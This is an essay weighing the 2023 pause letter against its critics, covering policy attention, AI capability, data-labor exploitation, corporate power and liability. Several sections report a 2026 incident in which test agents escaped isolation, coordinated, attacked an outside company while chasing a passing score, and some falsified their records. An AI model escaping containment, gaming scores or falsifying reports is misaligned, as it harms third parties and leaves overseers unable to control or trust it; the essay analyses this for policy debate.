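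Grunewald also looked at Google searches. Interest in "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" was higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before it, but interest in AI generally was growing after ChatGPT's release, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate its effect from that of interest in extinction. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about extinction were associated with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, but with fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics.

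The copyright result is the one that would worry an artist, but it is hard to interpret because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The model also depends on the assumption that nothing else affected both sets of searches, and a lawsuit, a new product or a television interview could easily have done so. Häggström acknowledges that such confounders prevent strong conclusions about cause, but notes that AI ethics had clearly gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023.

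The best evidence in the critics' own work suggests that studies of present harms are abundant. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) collected 167 papers on the risks of large AI models and sorted the dangers into 14 categories. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, and others with unreliable output, misinformation and propaganda. The researchers complained of a "visibility gap" between this literature and what governments discussed, which is different from a shortage of research.

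Their review can't show whether the warnings slowed such research, because their searches ended in 2023, and papers published by then mostly reflected earlier decisions about what to study. The review also left out books and commentary, and the team searched specifically for work on risks and harms, so we can't tell from the number of papers they found how many researchers moved into AI safety from elsewhere.

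Present harms also compete with one another for researchers' attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical papers have neglected addiction, lost skills and mental health in favor of other AI risks. The earlier risk lists it surveys include Weidinger's, which the pause letter cited in a footnote and which mostly covered discrimination, misinformation and other familiar concerns of AI ethics. If one set of concerns can draw attention away from another, the existing priorities of AI ethics may have done so too.

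### How warnings might change what lawmakers do

Hanna and Bender cared most about regulation, and it takes several steps to get from a warning about extinction to a neglected law. Swoboda and colleagues tried to set out these steps as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of current AI. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

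| Supposed effect | Their objection | What they grant |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and extra money could also help with present harms | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives were powerful already, and many academics and civil society groups also signed warnings | Lobbying for self-regulation can draw attention from present harms |
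| Companies steer debate toward future risks | Companies respond to present scandals too, as Google did when it withdrew a tool that made inaccurate and biased images | Abstract talk that plays down current harms could distract to some degree |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Rules that applied only to future capabilities could have this result |

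The philosophers also rejected the second premise, arguing that the total amount of attention is not always fixed. They accepted that some real choices remain. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do nothing to prevent it. They concluded that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

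One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which has an obvious interest in that verdict. The reasoning is mostly sound, but Swoboda and colleagues require critics to show all four effects, when any one of them might be enough to delay a law. They also write that there is "no evidence" that talk of extinction increased investment, but few people had looked for such evidence, so the question remains open.

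Their Californian example is more ambiguous than they suggest. Legislators spent time debating and passing the bill on catastrophic risk before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the critics worry about that use of time. But the same legislators also passed several bills about deepfakes, so the bill on catastrophic risk did not stop them from dealing with a present harm. Nobody can tell from the list of signed bills whether others failed for lack of time.

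Critics have a better example in the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered topics close to extinction risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues name this summit and the Hiroshima process, a series of G7 talks on AI, as cases where speculative risks dominated. They cite other scholars who share this complaint, but they did not measure how much time or text either process gave to each subject.

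The summit's organizers replied that they did not mean to minimize bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, where delegates discuss global warming and leave air pollution to others. The comparison is reasonable for risks that cross every border, although companies also sell biased software in many countries at once. The summit might never have taken place without the fear of extinction. In that case, its one roundtable on rights and fairness added to the time governments spent on present harms, even if it was a small share of the event.

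National politics offers less support for the critics. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the risks of advanced models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Lawmakers who repeat the distraction argument are aware of present harms, though they may repeat it because they saw the distraction happening.

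Friedrich gives a European example of how FLI's letter may have helped. A group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version, although they were skeptical about the original's more extreme fears, and Friedrich thinks this possibly sped up the EU's AI Act. That is a guess, since the EU had been working on the act for years before FLI's letter. The act requires developers to provide evidence that their products are reasonably safe, which someone could support out of concern for fairness or for survival. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

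Even a government with time for both problems might adopt a policy that helps with one and worsens the other. A reader of Friedrich's summary objected that some people who fear extinction want only a few companies to build advanced AI, because a race among fewer companies would be easier to slow down. This would concentrate power, which the counter-statement lists among the present harms. Friedrich replied that competition law and taxes could limit the damage. He may be right, but measuring how much attention each problem gets would not reveal this kind of harm, and critics might do better to argue about such policies directly.

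The experiments on public concern measured only what individuals thought after reading headlines or answering questions, so they cannot settle whether attention to extinction risk takes policymakers' attention from present harms. A minister's choice of topics for a summit depends on advisers, lobbyists and allied governments, and only partly on how worried voters are about biased software.

### What evidence would decide it

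To test whether warnings about extinction draw public concern away from present harms, researchers would need to make people choose between them. They could give each participant a fixed budget of, say, $100 to divide among campaigns against biased hiring software, deepfakes and the loss of human control, or let them sign only one of several petitions. They would also have to expose people to the warnings for months instead of minutes. If people who regularly read about extinction moved money away from present harms, and those who read equally alarming stories about something else did not, the critics would be right about the public. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that any such shift would be small, but their article does not include such a test.

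With complete grant records, researchers could compare foundations that started funding AI safety after the spring of 2023 with those that did not. If spending on AI ethics had been growing at similar rates in both groups, they could check whether it then grew more slowly in the first. This would account for the general boom in AI, which affected both groups. Rejected applications would be even more informative, because lists of grants omit projects that never received money. A similar study of research could follow individual scientists and see whether those who took up AI safety had previously worked on bias, on an unrelated AI topic or outside AI.

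Lawmakers' agendas are the hardest to study and matter most to Hanna and Bender's argument. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) sorts American federal documents by the type of risk they address, using categories that range from competition between developers to dangerous capabilities and the welfare of AI systems. A similar count for every year since about 2020 would show whether documents on present harms became rarer or only became a smaller share of a growing total. Researchers would still need to compare the results with those from legislatures that heard fewer warnings about extinction, and the count would miss bills that nobody had time to write. To find those, they would have to examine committee calendars and ask legislative staff what they had put aside, and for what. The answers would be direct evidence of distraction if staff had dropped a bill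 on a present harm from AI, such as biased hiring software, to work on catastrophic risk, but not if the dropped bill was on an unrelated subject such as fisheries.

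## Whether the feared systems were imaginary

FLI's letter said that laboratories were racing to build digital minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Gebru and her co-authors implied that such machines were fictional when they complained, in a passage printed by Fox Business, about the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". If such machines could never exist, any attention lawmakers gave to AI catastrophe would be wasted.

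Critics who call these systems imaginary could mean that AI will not match people at demanding tasks, that it has no mind and understands nothing, or that it will not act against its makers' intentions. A critic could be wrong about what AI can do and still be right that it has no mind.

FLI placed the most frightening machines in the future. In the letter, which Daily Nous reprinted, its drafters asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Both sides agreed that no such machine existed in 2023 but disagreed about whether companies were on the way to building one.

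### What FLI relied on in 2023

FLI supported its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" with a footnote, the letter's third, citing two works about GPT-4 from the same month. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of the model on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

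In her reply of 29 March, Bender ridiculed the Microsoft paper as science fiction and OpenAI's report as advertising. Neither source was independent, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI had also refused to disclose how it assembled the training data, how large the model was or how much computation it had used.

Secrecy about the training data makes exam scores much harder to interpret. If the questions and good answers were in that data, a high score may only show that the model can reproduce them. OpenAI said it had looked for such overlaps and reported the lower score where it found any, but outsiders could not repeat the check. The Microsoft team, which had not seen the full training data either, tried to avoid the problem by inventing odd tasks that were unlikely to be in it, such as writing code to draw a unicorn. That makes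 memorization a less likely explanation, but a paper built around chosen examples can't show how often the model fails.

Bender also objects to measuring intelligence at all. In her 2026 encyclopedia article, she calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept based on race science. The first draft of the Microsoft paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which also reported differences in average IQ between racial groups. That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't affect whether GPT-4 could pass a bar exam.

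Bender was right that the footnote was weak support for such a broad claim, but she did not show the claim was false. Later systems are a much better test of it.

### Matching people at demanding tasks

Bender told TIME in 2023 that nobody should expect a machine-learning system to learn "stuff that's not in its training data", because that would be "expecting magic". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said in a November 2024 lecture that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

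On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. A computer has checked the proof.

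Chance is a poor explanation for a result like this. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof has 1,000 steps and a program gets each one right 99% of the time. It would produce a fully correct proof about once in 23,000 attempts, and a program that got each step right half the time would essentially never succeed. Software that rejects bad steps reduces the luck a long search needs, but something still has to propose correct steps.

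Memorization doesn't explain it either, since there was no published solution for the agents to copy. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people deserve more of the credit for the idea, but the agents still turned it into a complete proof for a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

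Bender could reply that the training data contained the ingredients of the proof, though not the proof itself. That is probably true, but human mathematicians also build proofs from what they learned in earlier books and papers. If "in its training data" includes everything that can be built from that data, the limit she described to TIME rules out little.

One proof does not show that a system is competitive at "general tasks". Bender complained that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated products. This is still true of many products, but the boundary between language models and specialized programs, such as those that predict protein shapes, has become less clear. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests showed signs of binding for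 all five targets, though specialized biology models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

FLI was therefore closer to the truth about capability. Its letter overstated what anyone could demonstrate in March 2023, but companies have since built systems that do tasks only a few experts could have attempted.

### Acting against their makers' intentions

Bender thought companies could control their models, while FLI thought nobody could do so reliably. But neither she nor her three co-authors on the counter-statement ever claimed that AI systems would always do what companies wanted.

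The clearest evidence on this comes from a July 2026 incident, which three outside researchers investigated over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two worked for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third for the safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions on a computer. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a real company that employed Mitchell at the time of the counter-statement.

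Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and their search for another way to get a passing score led to the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, and the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it went beyond their assigned tasks. Some also falsified parts of their own records, though METR found this in only about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and always on a small scale.

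The pursuit of a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that could have ruined their own results, to get information for the others. OpenAI had not asked for this cooperation.

METR's account has some gaps. The researchers had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, although METR said that every redaction important to its conclusions was explained. These problems make the exact numbers less certain, but they leave little doubt that the agents attacked a company OpenAI had not told them to attack.

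The incident is somewhat less surprising because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into software. Hacking was part of the assignment, and the agents extended it to a target outside the test. The agents involved were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that they sought power for its own sake. OpenAI lost control of one experiment, which is far less than the "loss of control of our civilization" that FLI asked about.

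A critic could accurately call all this an engineering failure, in which OpenAI gave powerful software a faulty test and did not isolate it properly. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI to account, but it is also consistent with FLI's warning. The engineers had tried to keep the agents apart and failed, as one would expect if nobody could reliably control them.

Even some sympathetic readers of the Stochastic Parrots paper think its parrot metaphor fits such systems badly. The writer Eryk Salvaggio proposed the term "stochastic flocks" for groups of agents, and wrote in *On Flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests, that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing them.

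### Whether the systems understand anything

Bender's view of language models has changed little since the 2021 paper, where she and her coauthors argued that the models learn patterns of words but not their meanings. In her encyclopedia article, she accepts that today's models are more complex than early chatbots, but writes that "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". In a February 2026 interview with *El País*, she and Hanna said that readers imagine a mind behind AI text where there are "only numbers".

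Her main historical example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and adding a stock phrase, so a user who typed "You hate me" might get back "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum thought anyone who saw the rules would realize the program understood nothing. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private.

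Bender's explanation, also given in the 2021 paper, is that people make sense of any text by guessing what its writer meant, so even a very convincing conversation is weak evidence that a machine has a mind.

This is a strong argument against relying on impressions from a chat. It does not apply in the same way to a mathematical proof, which a computer can check without anyone having to imagine an intention behind it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue more broadly that even "the most flawless execution" of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, studies how people use technology.

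An example in Bender's encyclopedia article helps explain why performance can't settle the question. In the sentence "The police denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence", "they" probably means the police. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it probably mean the protesters. A French translator needs a different pronoun for each version because the French word for the police is feminine and singular. Bender says that patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but that choosing correctly in general requires understanding the sentence and knowing something about society.

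Suppose a program correctly translates both versions and thousands of similar sentences. One observer may conclude that it understands them, and another that patterns in text go further than anyone expected. We can't tell who is right from the translations alone, or from the Navier–Stokes proof. To make progress, researchers would have to agree on what they mean by "understanding" and then look at how the program works inside.

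However, if no performance could count as evidence of understanding, as Bender's defense implies, then we can't infer what a system will fail to do from its lack of understanding. Her earlier claim that models were right only by chance was a prediction about performance, and it has failed. If she now means only that the systems have no inner understanding of what they produce, she may be right, but that is no longer a reason to expect them to remain weak. The forum essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly complains that people keep using the criticism after its specific claims have been refuted, though it accepts that the 2021 paper made a reasonable case about the models of its time.

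Salvaggio (2026) reads the 2021 paper more sympathetically. The paper said that a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. He has the most trouble with the last claim, because companies use human ratings to adjust their models' responses to an imagined reader. As for a model of the world, he suggests that a language model may represent its own closed world, drawn from how people write, rather than the world outside. In his account, a chatbot that looked up whether a train had left the station would still only be responding to more text.

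OpenAI's agents are a harder case for this view. According to METR, they found an answer that the scoring program would probably have accepted, but they held back because they expected the program to check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. Much of what the agents did makes sense only in light of this mistake, and their conduct is hard to describe without saying that they had some model of the computer system around them, even if the model was wrong and consisted entirely of numbers.

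### Danger without a mind

Bender and Inie would object to much of this wording. They borrow the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs proving. He advised naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood something.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest replacements for many common terms. A "goal" becomes a "success condition", and an "AI agent" becomes a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", a name chosen partly because its initials sound unpleasant.

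Their advice improves some descriptions of the incident. METR wrote that agents often "expressed great excitement" when they found the message board, and quoted one agent's output, "We've found other agents!" A model trained on human writing can produce an exclamation without feeling anything, and the attack can be explained just as well without the word "excitement". "Belief" is harder to replace. The agents acted on a check that did not exist, and "success condition" describes the test OpenAI actually ran. An investigator needs some word for the agents' mistaken expectation, whether or not they have minds.

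Describing the incident in Bender and Inie's vocabulary also leaves the danger unchanged. In their terms, several hundred probabilistic, unverified software manipulators output commands that attacked Hugging Face's computers, although OpenAI had not intended this.

Bender describes chess programs as systems "for calculating good next moves", which attributes no thoughts to them, yet they beat nearly everyone. Software could likewise be dangerous if it can act on the world and is good at finding ways to satisfy a condition that differs from what people want. It would not need to understand what it is doing or care about the result.

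The step from there to a catastrophe is much less certain. To threaten a whole society, a system would probably need to pursue a goal over a long period, acquire far more resources and prevent people from shutting it down. OpenAI's agents coordinated for a few days in one company's test. FLI's largest fear is therefore still a forecast, though it is now based on existing systems and their observed behavior.

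Gebru was still rejecting that forecast in November 2026. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she told the podcaster Gil Duran (2026) that "magical machine gods don't exist". She said that when reporters asked how she knew, she told them they were asking the wrong person. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and said he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

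Gebru is right that people who predict a machine god should supply the evidence. But a regulator does not have to believe in one to worry about software that can solve a famous mathematical problem, or that attacks a company its makers never told it to attack. That worry would be mistaken only if the systems were much weaker or much easier to control than they proved to be in 2026.

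## Labor, corporate power and who should be held responsible

Gebru and her co-authors could object to how companies were making AI systems in 2023 without settling whether those systems might one day escape control. Their list of harms that FLI had neglected began with the exploitation of workers, the best-known case of which had become public ten weeks earlier.

### The workers who labeled text for OpenAI

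On 18 January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had relied on workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI needed labeled examples to train a filter that could recognize violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. It hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, whose Kenyan employees read and labeled passages of text. About three dozen people worked on the project. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had harmed them mentally.

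Sama disputed some of this. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Even on Sama's figures, the best-paid workers took home less than a third of that rate. The four had worried that people would blame a machine for what a company did, but here OpenAI assigned responsibility to its contractor. It confirmed that the work had contributed to ChatGPT's filter and said Sama was responsible for pay and psychological support.

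The Kenyan employees were doing a kind of safety work. FLI's drafters wanted developers to focus on making existing systems "more accurate, safe" and trustworthy, and in 2023 companies did much of that by paying people to label harmful text and rate answers. A pause might therefore have created more of these jobs, and nothing in the letter would have improved them.

In September 2023 eight members of Congress, led by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, wrote to nine companies about this "ghost work". They described employers who log workers' keystrokes, photograph them through webcams and lock their accounts without letting them appeal to a person (Office of Senator Markey, 2023). They cited a median wage of $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. That estimate came from a 2019 paper about the marketplace as a whole, so it is weak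 evidence of what AI companies were paying in 2023. They also wrote that up to a third of workers' time is unpaid, because they have to search and train for tasks. At that rate, tasks that appear to pay $9 an hour really pay $6.

The lawmakers argued that bad conditions also produce worse AI. A worker with little time to judge a chatbot's answer may approve a dangerous one. An AI safety researcher has reason to care about this, though the lawmakers' source for the claim that workers have little time was a tweet from the Alphabet workers' union. They had a better example of bias, in which YouTube had banned some LGBTQ videos because its raters lived in a country that censors such material, not because of a software error.

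The members of Congress gave the companies four weeks to answer questions about living wages, mental health care, appeals and union rights. They defined "your company" to include its contractors, subcontractors and the platforms it uses, so no company could give the answer OpenAI had given TIME. But individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply, and this group did not propose a law.

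The critics of the pause letter had helped bring this about. Kauffman and Hanna (2023) pointed out in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter* that the lawmakers cited research by DAIR and by Turkopticon, an organization of Mechanical Turk workers. Krystal Kauffman, Turkopticon's lead organizer, described mass rejection, in which an employer rejects everything a worker has submitted, keeps the data and pays nothing. She said Amazon had not wanted to work with her group on a solution.

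Labor groups have gathered much of the evidence since then. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labor rights organization Equidem interviewed 113 content moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded dozens of incidents of psychological harm. The Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 over a full year. Neither group used a random sample, and people with complaints are probably more willing to talk to a union, so these figures don't measure how common bad conditions are. But they show that the problem outlasted Sama's contract and exists in rich countries too.

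### What the letter said about jobs and power

Torres told Popular Science that the pause letter "says nothing about social justice" and ignores the harm OpenAI had already done, giving the Kenyan workers as an example. The drafters did leave out OpenAI's record, mentioning the company in the body of the letter only to agree with its statement about limiting computing power.

In the letter, FLI asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and called for institutions to cope with economic disruption. It wrote about jobs that AI might eliminate but not the jobs that go into making AI. The science writer Margaret Wertheim, in *AI as Symptom and Dream*, disliked the phrase "including the fulfilling ones", which she thought implied that computer scientists could decide whose work was worth saving. FLI may only have meant that even good jobs were at risk.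 Wertheim found just one person at an African institution among the first hundred signatories, and nobody from South America, which may help explain why the letter didn't mention the problems of Kenyan labelers.

The letter's drafters objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders" and wanted companies to face liability, but they did not discuss who owned the industry. Sarah Myers West, director of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social effects, thought this was a serious gap because Google and Microsoft were poised to dominate the American market, according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*.

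The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan went further. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reported their view that FLI had proposed nothing to reduce the harms of existing AI, such as careless misinformation, leaks of personal data and the unpaid use of artists' work. This is too strong, since FLI's proposals on liability and watermarking would both apply to products already on sale, but they were right that it proposed nothing to address the unpaid use of artists' work.

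FLI was not unusual in overlooking data workers. Five months before the letter, in Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Gebru, Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli complained that labor exploitation was "not central" to the debate about AI ethics either. They reported that some workers earned as little as $1.46 an hour after tax. Many of FLI's critics had only recently begun to correct the same omission in their own field.

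### Who owns the computers

The critics' warning about concentrated power has held up well. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so plans for a single year are easier to interpret. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

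Few newcomers could match this, and those that did would have to keep spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a company that stops buying soon falls behind. The largest AI data center on Epoch's list, at an estimated 946 megawatts, is Colossus 2, which belongs to the AI company of Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter.

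But heavy spending by a handful of companies does not give them control over everyone who uses AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. That month, two US House committee chairs reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models of this kind because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize.

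A business that can switch to a free model is harder to overcharge. But the best models are still closed, and large companies make many of the open ones. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon also rents out computers that customers might use to run Ergo.

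Downloadable weights therefore reduce the power of any one developer more than they reduce the power of the companies that own data centers. They don't help the people who label data, because a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data secret and paying its contractors low wages.

### What each side asked governments to do

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) expanded on its demands in a brief, *Policymaking In The Pause*, published on 12 April 2023, three weeks after the date on the letter. A forum post, *FLI report policymaking in the pause*, lists the brief's seven recommendations. The post's writer judged them by whether they would reduce existential risk, and thought they pointed in reasonable directions but were far from ready to become law.

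| Measure | Pause letter | FLI's April brief | Counter-statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking or labeling synthetic media | Yes, and to track leaked models | Yes, through standards for AI-generated content | Yes; people should always know what is synthetic |
| Liability | Yes, for "AI-caused harm" | Yes | Yes; builders should answer for what their products produce |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, mandatory for some systems | Not mentioned |
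| Disclosure of training data | Not mentioned | Not among the seven recommendations | Yes, along with model architectures |
| Tracking of computing power | Yes | Yes, with regulated access | Not mentioned |
| Public research funding | Yes, for technical safety | Yes, for technical safety | Not mentioned |
| Protection for workers who make AI | Not mentioned | Not among the seven recommendations | Yes, by preventing exploitative practices |

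Both sides wanted watermarking and liability. They probably agreed on audits too, although the four did not ask for any. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution strongly endorsed independent audits as a way to "check corporate claims", although he thought the letter's hypothetical dangers bore little relation to real models. Disclosing training data would also help with FLI's aims, because outsiders can audit a model more thoroughly when they know what went into it.

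Among the remaining demands, FLI's most distinctive measures apply to systems that are powerful or take a great deal of computing to train, while the four wanted rules that apply to companies because of how they behave. The pause and the tracking of computing power would not affect a small firm that copies artists' work without permission and pays its labelers $2 an hour, but every demand in the counter-statement would. If a company training a huge new model paid everyone well, documented all its data and accepted full liability, the four would have little left to ask for except a say for the people the model affects, but FLI would still want the training to stop.

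FLI and the industry's critics differed in emphasis. FLI's pause would also have restrained companies, and the critics also wanted action before a product went on sale. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), written for the debate on the European Union's AI Act, argued that general-purpose models carry risks that nobody can deal with effectively "at the application layer", meaning in the products built on them. It called for regulation that begins during development and makes companies accountable for their data and design choices. An AI safety researcher could support this for quite different reasons.

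Each approach has a typical way of failing. Witnesses at a 2023 Senate hearing proposed licenses for powerful AI. Myers West feared this would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which companies get their license, carry on as before and avoid real liability, according to AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. FLI's proposed certification could fail in the same way. Liability only works if the injured person can find out who caused the injury, afford a lawyer and sue in a court with jurisdiction over the company, and a Sama employee in Kenya might be unable to do any of these.

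### The phrase "AI-caused harm"

FLI wanted "liability for AI-caused harm", while the four researchers insisted that accountability belongs to builders and not to artifacts. The two demands are compatible. Software has no money and cannot appear in court, so liability has to fall on a person or an organization.

FLI's later position paper shows why the four were nevertheless suspicious. It called for a legal framework that guarantees "the accountability of AI systems" (Future of Life Institute, 2023), almost exactly the expression they had objected to. But the next sentences are about the incentives of producers and compensation for the people they injure, so FLI was proposing much the same thing as the four, in poor wording.

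Others took the argument about responsibility further than the counter-statement had. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, wrote that any harm from AI, present or future, results directly from deliberate human decisions. Wertheim argued for regulating the people and companies behind AI, not "the technology per se".

"Deliberate" is accurate for some harms. OpenAI, for example, chose a contractor and agreed on a price. The word fits other harms badly, because people also do damage through carelessness or ignorance. A driver who crashes after skipping a brake inspection did not decide to crash, but is still legally responsible. A company can likewise be at fault for what its software does even when nobody there wanted it or knew exactly how it would happen. But investigators need to know how a system fails before they can say what its builder should have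 done, so regulating companies well requires a good deal of attention to the technology.

Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, prompted it to "undress" real people in pictures without their consent. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026), Grok produced about 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days, and nearly half sexualized women. xAI's terms of service prohibited violating a person's privacy, but the company had no apparent safeguard to prevent such violations. Human Rights Watch blamed reckless technology companies. The case clearly illustrates the four's argument about corporate responsibility, since Grok was doing what users told it to do and no loss of control was involved.

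Human Rights Watch also made the software the subject of the sentence when it wrote that "Grok generated" the images, but it still held the companies responsible. American state legislators did something similar that September. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they described agents "scheming" to cheat on tests and warned of models "going rogue". Bender would object to this vocabulary, but the legislators still knew who built the models and had sponsored laws to regulate those companies. Ordinary readers may be easier to mislead than legislators.

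### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a flawed test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

The attack was both a loss of control, as FLI could argue, and a case of corporate carelessness, as the four could argue. California has sued OpenAI over the carelessness because it cannot sue the agents.

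But to win, the state may need the kind of evidence FLI relied on. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have predicted that isolated agents would find a way to communicate and then attack that particular company. Under ordinary negligence law, a defendant usually must have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, though not the exact sequence of events. FLI warned in 2023 that nobody could predict or reliably control such systems. A company that has heard this warning for three years has less excuse for not foreseeing such harm, even if it could not have guessed the details.

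Bender's view also helps the state. If companies can control their models through careful choices and safeguards, as she argued in March 2023, then OpenAI should have done so. If FLI is right that reliable control is not yet possible, it is harder to say which safeguards would have been adequate. Perhaps none would have been, and OpenAI should not have run the test at all. A court that reached this conclusion would be using the remedy the four favored to impose something close to the pause FLI called for.

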